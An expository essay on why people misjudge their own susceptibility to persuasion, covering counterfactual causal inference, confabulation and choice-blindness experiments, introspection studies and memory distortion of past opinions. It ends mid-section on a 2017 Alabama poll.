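# Why people misjudge what persuades them and how easily they are influenced

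## What influence is and how it is measured

A self-report of influence is a statement someone makes about what has shaped their own beliefs, choices or conduct, or about what would shape them. Examples are "the debate changed my mind", "advertising doesn't work on me" and "I would have walked out". Pollsters, marketers and doctors act on such statements every day, and psychologists, political scientists and economists have checked many of them against experiments. The statements are often wrong. Some people miss an influence that moved them and others report one that did not, though plenty of self-reports are correct. The psychologists Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty concluded in a review that "people can err in either direction" about whether their attitudes have changed (quoted in Graham and Coppock, 2021, *Asking About Attitude Change*).

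Checking a self-report takes a measure of influence that does not come from the person concerned, and a definition exact enough to count with.

### The main terms

Influence is any difference that an outside factor makes to what a person believes, chooses or does. It need not be intentional. For example, rain influences a voter's behaviour if it keeps them at home. Persuasion is the narrower case of influencing beliefs or attitudes through communication, as when a neighbour wins a sceptic's support for a cycle lane by explaining that it would cut accidents outside the school.

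Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one's opinion has changed. A social psychology textbook from W. W. Norton describes research on compliance as the study of how to get people to agree to something you want, such as a favour, a donation or a sale. An office worker who gives ten pounds when a colleague asks for sponsorship for a charity run, but still thinks the charity wastes its money, has complied without changing their opinion. Obedience is compliance with an order from someone seen as an authority, as when a driver turns round because a police officer at a roadblock tells them to. Conformity means going along with what other people do, and it needs no request. A diner who wanted dessert but goes without because everyone else at the table has declined has conformed.

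A person's conduct can therefore change without their opinion changing, and they may be right that their opinion stayed the same. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, for example, many participants objected to what an experimenter told them to do but did it anyway. In *Social Influence*, a review of research on compliance and conformity, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) stress influence that is subtle and works outside awareness. They trace people's susceptibility (how far their beliefs or conduct would shift under a given influence) to three ordinary goals: seeing the world accurately, keeping good relations with others, and thinking well of oneself.

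Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. A salesman manipulates a customer if he invents a rival buyer so that the customer will sign before thinking, but not if he shows the customer an honest comparison of running costs, even if the customer signs just as quickly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the same distinction. In rational persuasion, the speaker offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. In manipulation, the speaker bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to scrutinise. People have no need to resist rational persuasion, because changing one's mind for good reasons is how reasoning is supposed to work.

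Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the proposals into roughly three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The third family covers cases like one that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King devised in 1986. A patient doubts that a drug is the best course but agrees to take it for the sake of the relationship with the doctor, who would plainly be upset by a refusal. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted this as manipulation, since the doctor has neither forced nor convinced the patient.

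One influential proposal defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits a surgeon who steers patients toward an operation by citing "90% survival" rather than "10% fatality", a framing that seems to make them more willing to accept it. It fits nagging and guilt trips much less well, since their targets almost always notice them. Whether an influence was manipulative is a separate question from whether the person noticed it. People can recognize a guilt trip and still give in, or accept the conclusion of a good argument and forget where it came from.

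### The outcome nobody can see

To say that an argument influenced a woman's view of a policy is to compare two situations. In one she hears the argument; in the other she does not, and everything else is the same. Statisticians write Y(1) for her opinion in the first situation and Y(0) for her opinion in the second. The influence of the argument on her is the difference:

influence = Y(1) − Y(0)

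If a person would back a policy after hearing an argument for it (score 1) but not otherwise (score 0), the argument's influence is 1. If she would back the policy either way, the influence is 0, however much she enjoyed the argument. If the argument puts her off a policy she would otherwise have backed, the influence is −1.

She either hears the argument or does not. If she does, Y(1) happens and Y(0) becomes a counterfactual, what would have happened without the influence. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even the woman herself cannot observe the effect, because although she knows her present opinion and may remember last week's, she never lived through a version of this week in which she missed the argument.

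A person's opinion last week is a poor substitute for the opinion they would hold now if they had not heard the message. Holland points out that comparing a unit before and after assumes that it would behave the same way at different times and that the first trial does not affect the second. These assumptions hold well enough for a light switch but not for opinions, because news and moods change and people can't unhear an argument. Suppose a run of bad headlines would have made a man's support for a policy collapse this week, but a good speech kept it where it was. He would truthfully report that his opinion had not changed, even though the speech influenced him.

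Some counterfactuals are easy to guess. Graham and Coppock give the example of a skydiver who lands safely by parachute and can be confident that the fall would have been fatal without it. A commuter who handed over a wallet at knifepoint knows that the threat was the reason. People have much less to go on when they guess what they would have thought of a tax bill if they had not read a certain article.

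### What random assignment adds

Researchers get round the problem by giving up on the individual and asking about the average. They take a large number of people and let chance decide, person by person, who hears the argument and who goes into a control group that does not. Because chance alone makes the decision, the two groups will on average be alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including the opinion their members would hold without the argument. The control group's average can then stand in for the missing Y(0) of the hearers, and the hearers' average for the missing Y(1) of the controls. In Holland's terms, the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages:

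average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Researchers can estimate each term on the right from people who were actually in the situation it describes. The result is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between people randomly exposed to an influence and people not exposed.

Measuring a message's influence requires that chance determine who is exposed to it. Viewers of Fox News vote Republican more often than other Americans, but conservatives are also more likely to watch it, so a raw comparison of viewers with non-viewers mixes the channel's effect with the audience's prior leanings. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) uses this case to explain why economists look for situations in which exposure is nearly random, such as the channel's arrival on some local cable systems and not others.

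The size of an effect also depends on what it is compared with. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who discussed a topic with an AI model against people who read information cards about it, which were also slanted. The difference between the groups measures the conversation's effect beyond that of slanted reading, which may be much smaller than its effect compared with no information at all. It also doesn't show how the conversation changed beliefs. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a shift in belief may come from honest reasons, manipulative tactics or both.

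### Four kinds of self-report

Set against this notation, everyday statements about influence make quite different claims.

"I took the flat because of the light" implies that the speaker would have chosen differently if the flat had been darker but otherwise identical. "The debate changed my mind" reports a change. If the speaker means that the debate caused it, the claim is that their opinion after the debate, Y(1), differs from what it would have been without the debate, Y(0). "Advertising works on other people more than on me" compares advertising's effect on the speaker with its effect on everyone else, so it can be wrong because the speaker misjudges their own susceptibility, other people's, or both.

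"I would refuse" is a prediction about how a person would act under an influence they have not yet faced. It concerns only Y(1), so it is the easiest of the four to check: researchers can put people in the situation and observe what they do. For the others, at least one of the two outcomes being compared can never be observed, so researchers must either rely on group averages or design an experiment in which they know something about the cause that the participant does not.

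### How many people moved without saying so

Group averages can still reveal mistaken self-reports. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to hear an argument for a policy or to hear nothing. Afterwards, 60% of those who heard the argument support the policy, compared with 50% of the control group. This example ignores sampling error for now.

If the argument had moved nobody, about 50% of the listeners would back the policy, as in the control group. The extra 10% of listeners who back it must be people who would not have done so otherwise, so the argument moved at least that many.

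The researchers then ask the hearers whether the argument changed their position, and 4% say yes. Even if all of them are right, another 6% changed position without saying so. If some of the 4% are wrong, more than 6% did.

The 10% is a minimum because movements in opposite directions cancel out. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a bare example from website testing. Half of users click on the old version of a page and half click on the new one. Perhaps the redesign affected nobody. Perhaps it turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. The averages are identical either way. In the policy example, all hearers fall into four types, and the same 60% and 50% fit very different mixtures of them:

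| Type of hearer | Backs the policy without the argument | Backs it with the argument | Share if movement is smallest | Share if movement is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs it either way | Yes | Yes | 50% | 10% |
| Moved towards it | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Moved away from it | Yes | No | 0% | 40% |
| Backs it neither way | No | No | 40% | 0% |

In both share columns, support is 60% with the argument and 50% without it, but the argument changed the views of a tenth of the audience in one column and nine tenths in the other.

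Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, set out the general form. Let p₁ be the share of hearers who back the policy, p₀ the share of controls who do, and t the unknown share of people who would back it either way. Then:

- moved towards = p₁ − t
- moved away = p₀ − t
- moved in either direction = p₁ + p₀ − 2t

The share t cannot be larger than p₁ or p₀, since people who would back the policy either way are among the supporters in both groups. Movement is smallest when t is as large as possible, and it then equals d, the absolute difference between p₁ and p₀. If a share s of the hearers say the argument moved them, and s is smaller than d, then a share of at least d − s moved without saying so.

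If the argument pushed nobody the wrong way, the minimum is the exact share of people who changed sides. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, note that this "no backlash" assumption is common in research on persuasion but can fail, for instance when a heavy-handed message annoys people. Economists who accept it often report a persuasion rate, which is the average effect divided by the share of people who didn't already agree. Here that is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%, meaning the argument won over one in five of the people it could have won over. Without the assumption, 20% is only a minimum.

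Measured influence can be very small, even for events with a reputation for swinging elections. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) reanalyzed data on 56 televised election debates in seven countries, looking at whether the vote people said they intended matched the vote they later cast. Assuming that debates do not confuse voters who had already decided, they estimated that the average effect was at most 0.7 percentage points and the persuasion rate at most about 3%.

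Knowing something about the audience can raise the minimum share of people the argument must have moved. Suppose half the people in the policy experiment are under 45. Among them, support is 80% with the argument and 50% without it. Among the older half, it is 40% with the argument and 50% without it. Overall support is still 60% and 50%, but the argument must have moved at least 30% of the younger half toward support and at least 10% of the older half away from it. Together they make up 20% of all hearers, twice the original minimum. A yes-or-no question also misses some changes in opinion, because a hearer who went from furious opposition to mild doubt still counts as a non-supporter.

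Sampling error, by contrast, can make the ten-point gap an overestimate. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about four points either way, so a careful researcher would claim that the argument moved at least about 6% of people. The margin shrinks with more participants.

Adding more participants to an experiment will not reveal which hearers moved. Zhang and Richardson show that if support in both groups is between 5% and 95%, the results of even an enormous trial are compatible with a given person having moved towards the policy, away from it or not at all. A prediction meant to hold for 95% of people cannot exclude any of the three. A hearer who says the argument did not move them may well be right, but the experiment rules out that everyone who says so is right.

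It is harder to show that people overstate an argument's influence on them. Suppose 30% of the hearers say the argument brought them round to the policy. They could all be right even though the gap is only ten points, because the table is consistent with as many as 50% having moved towards the policy, so long as enough others moved away. The researchers can put the true figure at 10% only if they can rule out such backlash. In that case, at least 20% of the hearers have credited the argument with a change it did not make.

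## Why people misidentify the causes of their choices

A randomized experiment can show that an argument persuaded some of its listeners without showing which ones. People who explain their own choices claim to know more than that, because they name the cause in their own case. A woman who is asked why she took a job or what she likes about a friend will have an answer within seconds. The social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people do not get such answers by observing their own minds.

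Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the products of thought from the process that creates them. When a man is asked for his mother's maiden name, it comes to him at once, but he can't explain how he found it, because he is aware only of the result of the memory search. They thought judgements and choices work the same way. People know what they decided, what they were paying attention to, and what they feel and intend, but not how one of these led to another.

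People are stumped by questions about memory, but they explain their choices fluently. If they can't see the process behind a choice, their explanation must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that it comes from general theories about what makes people do things. For example, a man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he has asked himself why anyone enjoys a party, chosen the obvious reason, and at most checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

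Such theories are often right. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. The claim is that even correct explanations come from these theories, and researchers can test two of its predictions. People's explanations should be wrong when the real cause is one that nobody would think of, and an outsider who holds the same theories should be able to explain a person's choice about as well as the person can.

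### Stockings and detergent

In the best-known test of whether people can identify the causes of their choices, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The test was presented as a consumer survey, and the four pairs, laid out in a row, were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, and most seemed to find the question strange. Position also affected choices when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

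These shoppers didn't recognize that position had influenced their choice. It is unclear why position mattered, but Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people carry over a habit of shopping around and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items. Whatever the reason, the pairs were identical, so anyone who credited the knit or the sheerness was wrong about what set the chosen pair apart. The shoppers' failure to mention position is stronger evidence that they missed its influence than their denials are. As Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged, a shopper who suspected that position had swayed her might not want to look foolish by admitting it.

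Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in their word-association experiment. They had 81 male students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to make particular answers more likely later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. The students said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs.

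When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To test whether this was insight, the researchers estimated how many students each pair had actually influenced by comparing students who had learned it with students who had not. They then divided the number of students who claimed an influence by this estimate, so a result of 100% would mean that the right number had claimed it. Across the eight words, the result ranged from 0% to 244%. For some words, nobody noticed the pair's influence, while for others, far more students reported an influence than the pair had probably influenced.

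People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In another of the experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too. However, the scene is so harrowing that readers may have rated its impact near the top of the seven-point scale even without the description, leaving little room for the description to raise the ratings.

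Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to be wrong in them, so the experiments can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. They also admitted that their own guesses about which factors would matter had been no better than the participants'.

### Comparing participants with outsiders

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the prediction about outsiders. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts independently: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent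 and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how much each fact had affected each rating. The researchers compared these reports with each fact's true average effect on the ratings.

A separate group of observers never saw the file and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her.

The results are correlations, which run from 1 (two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one set rises as the other falls).

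| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew almost exactly what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with predictions that correlated 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three ratings, readers' reports had little or nothing to do with what had influenced them, and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories. They proposed that a correct explanation should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

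The figures are less reliable than they look. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so a single odd result can change it a lot. Opposite reactions also cancel out in the averages. If the spilled coffee charmed half the readers and annoyed the rest, the experiment could not show that any of them had reported her own reaction correctly.

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers had access to what had swayed them. They also objected that nobody could prove the theory wrong, because a bad explanation of a choice counts as lack of access and a good one counts as a good guess. Nisbett and Wilson also did not define the mental processes that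 people supposedly cannot report, so a defender of the theory can reclassify anything people turn out to know about their own thinking as a product rather than a process.

The comparison with observers partly answers the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because a participant who did better than the observers would count against it. Equal accuracy is harder to interpret. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test, because the two groups may reach the same answer in different ways. Two people who agree on the time may have looked at different clocks. Similarly, participants might have observed their own thinking about the applicant's intelligence while observers relied on common knowledge. This defence is weaker for the other three ratings, where both groups made the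 same errors.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Research on this comparison stalled during the 1980s. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) counted 2,633 citations of the 1977 article by May 2006 but found no experimental programme that continued its work. They thought this was partly because nobody knew what a genuine report of one's reasons should look like, so researchers had nothing to compare a doubtful one with. They and their co-workers devised an experiment in which the researcher knows that something is wrong with the participant's explanation but the participant does not.

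A participant looks at photographs of two women's faces and chooses the one they find more attractive. The experimenter then presents the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asks the participant to explain the choice. On a few of those trials, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick with doubled cards to hand over the face the participant rejected. The researchers record whether the participant notices at the time, and ask again in an interview at the end. In the original experiment, published in 2005, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

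A later version gave 80 people fifteen pairs of faces each, with four seconds to decide on each pair and three swaps per person. They detected 66 of the 240 swaps (27.5%). People praised big and beautiful eyes, a shapely mouth and "a generous nose" in faces they had rejected moments earlier. One said the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend.

The researchers had expected explanations of a swapped face to be vaguer, less emotional and less certain than explanations of a chosen one. In the 2005 experiment, raters who did not know which explanations were which found no such differences. Johansson and colleagues then compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped faces with that of 228 explanations of faces that people had really chosen. They counted types of words and used a statistical method that compares texts by which words tend to appear together, and found very few differences.

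When someone is handed the photograph they rejected and cites the nose as a reason for choosing it, they are describing the face in front of them, not remembering why they chose the other one. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when they are handed the photograph they chose, because remembered and invented reasons may sound alike. The evidence also comes from choices between strangers' faces, seen for a few seconds, with nothing at stake.

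Choice blindness also occurs with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021, *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*), even though most people expect to know what they think. A participant in such a study can defend an answer to a moral or political question that they did not give. In this literature, confabulating means giving a false account of oneself without meaning to deceive.

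Rebouillat and colleagues studied when people accept a choice they didn't make as their own. Thirty participants looked at a face and a spiral laid over each other on a screen and chose freely which to concentrate on. A computer inferred their choice from electrodes on the scalp. A picture then appeared as feedback, and on a quarter of the trials it was the opposite of the one inferred. Participants who accepted the wrong picture were more confident than those who reported their choice correctly. They accepted it mainly when the brain signal favouring either image was weak and variable.

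This suggests that people rely on outside cues when their internal cues are weak. But the computer identified the right image only about 78% of the time in practice trials where the researchers knew the answer. Some of the "wrong" feedback must therefore have been right, and participants who confidently agreed with it were not mistaken. The computer presumably made the most errors when the signal was weak, which could explain part of the result.

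### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what they attended to if someone asks soon afterwards and asks specifically. The information is then still in short-term memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind, or is easy to retrieve. When people are asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer.

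Many of the questions in the 1977 review required people to supply a counterfactual, which, as Holland showed, nobody can observe. One experimenter asked people why they had accepted stronger electric shocks than the average participant, but they had never compared themselves with the average participant. Readers of *Rabbit, Run* had to say how a passage had changed the impact of the scene, but they had not read the scene without it.

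When the question suits what people have in mind, their reports can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon discuss a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated their rule on each trial and then put the card in one of two piles. The original researchers reported that people chose the correct pile 71.8% of the time but stated a correct rule on only 48.4% of trials, as if they knew more than they could say. With two piles, however, anyone who doesn't know the rule will still be right half the time. If k is the share of trials on which people know the answer, then

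k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718

and k is 0.436, slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated a correct rule. Two other psychologists, Dulany and O'Connell, repeated the experiment and found that participants put the card where their stated rule said it should go on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two camps also interpret an old experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon note that the people who didn't report the hint said the solution came in a single step, while everyone who described several steps did report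 it. On their view, people failed to report the hint when they had no intermediate thoughts to remember. But Nisbett and Wilson drew attention to the participants who got a useless hint before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped, which looks much more like theorising than incomplete memory.

Delay can't explain the stocking shoppers' mistake, since they gave their reasons as soon as they had announced a choice. Inattention may explain it, since they were presumably examining the fabric and not thinking about the order. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the stocking case, defends introspection by arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper can be fully aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one pair without knowing that their order tipped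 the comparison. That is a fair defence of introspection, but the shoppers were still wrong about what influenced them when they denied that the order had affected their choice.

### Choosing homes and films

Nisbett and Wilson knew of some evidence against their pessimism about how well people can identify the causes of their choices. When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers say how heavily they weigh various indicators, they are at least partly right, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to training. A stockbroker who has learned what to look for could state the rules before evaluating any shares, and so could a colleague with the same training.

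In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States on choices that people are not trained to make, such as which holiday home to rent. In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films, with features such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one of the films they picked. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each feature.

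To check these ratings, the researchers needed to work out from the choices alone how much each feature had counted. Their basic model gives every home a score:

score = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen quality) + … and so on for all nine features

Each feature has a value from 0 to 1. Each person has their own weights, which run from −1 to 1 and are negative for things the person wants to avoid. Suppose a woman's weights are 0.75 for size, 0.20 for the kitchen and zero for everything else. A big home with a poor kitchen (size 0.9, kitchen 0.1) scores 0.695 for her, and a medium-sized home with a good kitchen (size 0.5, kitchen 0.8) scores 0.535. She will usually choose the big one, and the wider the gap in scores, the more reliably she will choose the home with the higher score.

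The researchers can see her choices but not her weights, so they infer the weights from the choices. If she keeps taking the smaller home with the better kitchen, the weights above must be wrong. A computer searches for the weights that best explain all 100 choices. It also tests shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature or counting how many features favour each home. Only 40% of participants seem to have used the full weighting. When the researchers tried the method on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

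Because each person chose many times, the researchers could estimate what influenced that person, and not just the group. To do this, they had to assume that the weight a person gave each factor stayed the same throughout, the kind of assumption Holland warned about. Their checks suggested that this assumption was not badly wrong.

For each participant, Morris and colleagues then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes, and fewer of those choosing films, had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with one in six expected from guessing.

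The researchers also repeated the comparison with outside observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one participant, clicked along with them, and earned more money the better they described that person's weights. The choosers had no such incentive but still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. By the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, the choosers were aware of what had guided their choices.

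People who correctly identify the causes of their choices may not have done so by introspection. A man may know from past experience that he hates small homes, which an observer would not know. Morris and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation, but two findings count against it. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate than others, and observers who were demographically similar to the chooser were no more accurate than other observers.

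The result was higher than decision scientists expected. The researchers described the homes task to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three people. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32.

Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves, explained the difference. How well people think they know themselves is therefore a poor guide to whether their explanations are right.

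The conditions favored accurate introspection. Every feature had a label, participants had to look at each pair for at least seven seconds, and the researchers excluded about a fifth of recruits, mostly for failing checks on attention, comprehension and consistency. The results show that people can explain some choices accurately, but they don't show that people usually do.

### Reasons and other influences

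These findings would fit together if people know how they weighed the features they attended to but miss influences they never thought of as reasons. Size is a reason to rent a home, but hardly anyone would see being at the end of the row as a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. A shopper could therefore be right that she cares more about sheerness than colour, yet wrong to deny that position swayed her. Likewise, someone who says "I took the flat because of the light" may well be right that the light counted for more than the kitchen, but is much less able to say that it made no difference which flat they saw last.

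The word-association experiment supports this account and refines it. The students had paid attention to the word pairs and could recite them minutes later, but they never connected the pairs with naming a detergent. The same may be true of the bystanders in other experiments who knew that other people were present but denied that this had stopped them from helping.

Some results don't fit the reconciliation. Attractiveness and spilled coffee are ordinary reasons for liking or disliking a job applicant, and the file mentioned both, yet readers' reports about liking did not match the true effects. The disputed statistics may explain that mismatch, but they can't explain the result of another of the 1977 experiments. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a foreign accent, and he behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version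 found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. But he had the same face and accent in both versions, and most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version had confused cause and effect, because their dislike of the teacher had made them find his accent irritating.

These students had attended to the accent and treated it as a reason, but they were still mistaken, so the reconciliation needs a further condition. In the homes task, the features were presented separately, and people made a hundred trade-offs in which they gave up one feature to get another. A teacher's manner and accent are experienced together, as are the details of a scene in a novel. To say what one of them contributed, a person has to imagine the experience without it, and Ericsson and Simon thought people could not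 answer that kind of question from memory. The same may be true of the faces in the choice-blindness experiments, since people take in a face as a whole. Morris and colleagues likewise think it plausible that people are less aware of an influence when nobody has set it out for them in a table.

They also suggest testing the reconciliation more directly by adding a subtle visual cue to the homes task, since such cues can shift choices of this kind. If people miss only the influences they do not think of as reasons, participants should still accurately describe the weight they gave to size and kitchens but leave out the cue. If they also reported the cue's effect correctly, it would be hard to explain how they knew about it without introspection. The published studies cannot replace this test. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side, and they excluded anyone who chose homes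 or films from the same side on more than 80% of trials. This rule removes careless clickers, but it would also remove anyone who was that strongly influenced by position.

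## Why people misreport changes in their own opinions

People who explain a choice have to know what caused it, but to say "the debate changed my mind" they also have to know whether their opinion changed, which means comparing it with what they used to think. When an argument has changed their opinion, they tend to remember the old one as closer to the new one than it was, so they miss some or all of the change. But when a pollster asks whether an event made them more or less favourable, many report changes that didn't happen.

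### Memory for past opinions

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, describe a classic experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. High-school students gave their views on bussing pupils to achieve racial integration. They then discussed the subject in small groups of students who agreed with them, plus one member who was secretly working with the researchers and argued hard for the other side. The students shifted towards that member's position. When they later tried to recall their original answers, their recollections were closer to their new views than to the answers they had first given.

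Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test with written arguments. They recruited 128 psychology students who, at the start of term, had firmly believed or disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a randomly assigned text of about 1,900 words on the research, which either supported or opposed the student's view. The students then rated their belief again on the same nine-point scale and, on a separate sheet, tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term.

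In the table, 1 stands for the firmest version of a student's original view and 9 for the firmest version of the opposite view.

| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supported the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Students who read the opposing text moved 1.79 points on average but remembered moving only 0.44 points, about a quarter as far. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result (1.74 points of movement, 0.44 remembered).

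The students who read a supportive text also drifted a little towards the middle, probably because the researchers had picked people with extreme answers, some of which were flukes they wouldn't repeat. Comparing the two groups removes that drift. The opposing text moved beliefs 1.37 points further than the supportive text did, and it moved recollections of the original belief 0.93 points further. The students had given their original answers weeks before they read the text, so the text must have distorted their recollection of those answers.

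Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the error. Students who were better at recognising sentences from the text, or at answering questions about it, were no more accurate about their old beliefs.

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct their old opinions more than they retrieve them. They start from what they think now and consider whether opinions of that kind usually change. Most people assume that theirs are stable, so they infer that the old opinion was close to the new one. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices, in which people also use a general theory to infer something they cannot observe. Ross's theory also implies that people who expect to have changed will overestimate how much they did. Graham and Coppock cite some evidence for this from research in which people exaggerated how much their personalities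 had improved over the years.

People trying to remember what number they circled on an opinion scale two months ago can sensibly start from their present opinion. But their guess is likely to be wrong if something has just changed that opinion and they don't allow for the change.

People make the same error outside the laboratory. *From Primary to Presidency* (Grady, Ditto and colleagues, 2023) followed American voters through the 2016 presidential election. In May, 602 people rated four candidates from 0 to 100. Just before the vote in November, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their May ratings. Democrats who had not wanted Hillary Clinton as their nominee gave her an average of 42 in May and 51 just before the vote, but they remembered giving her 47 in May.

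The researchers then predicted each remembered rating from the rating the person had actually given in May and the one they gave in the autumn. On a standardised scale, the autumn rating had a weight of 0.58 and the actual May rating 0.37, so voters' autumn opinions predicted what they remembered thinking in May better than their actual May opinions did.

Some of this apparent forgetting may be noise in the ratings. Suppose a woman's settled view of Clinton is 50, but in May she happens to drag the slider to 42. If she answers 50 in the autumn and recalls answering 50 in May, she will look as if she changed her mind and forgot, though she did neither. This objection applies less to the spanking experiments, because participants were assigned their texts at random.

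People remembered a definite choice much better than how much they had liked a candidate. About nine in ten Democrats correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton for the nomination. Grady and colleagues expected voters to falsely remember supporting the eventual nominee more often than other candidates, but found no reliable evidence of this in either party.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the autumn, the voters who were surest of their memories were the ones whose memories most closely matched their current opinions. In January the researchers explained the bias to the roughly 300 remaining participants and asked whether it might have affected them. Only 24% said that it might have or that they had no idea. Some of the others may have been right, since the bias wouldn't have distorted the memories of voters whose opinions had never changed.

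### Questions that ask about change

Many polls overstate how much people's opinions change. Forgetting can't explain this, because it would make polls understate change. Before Alabama's election for the US Senate in 2017, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely. Among evangelical Christians, more people answered "more likely" than "less likely", and many commentators were appalled.

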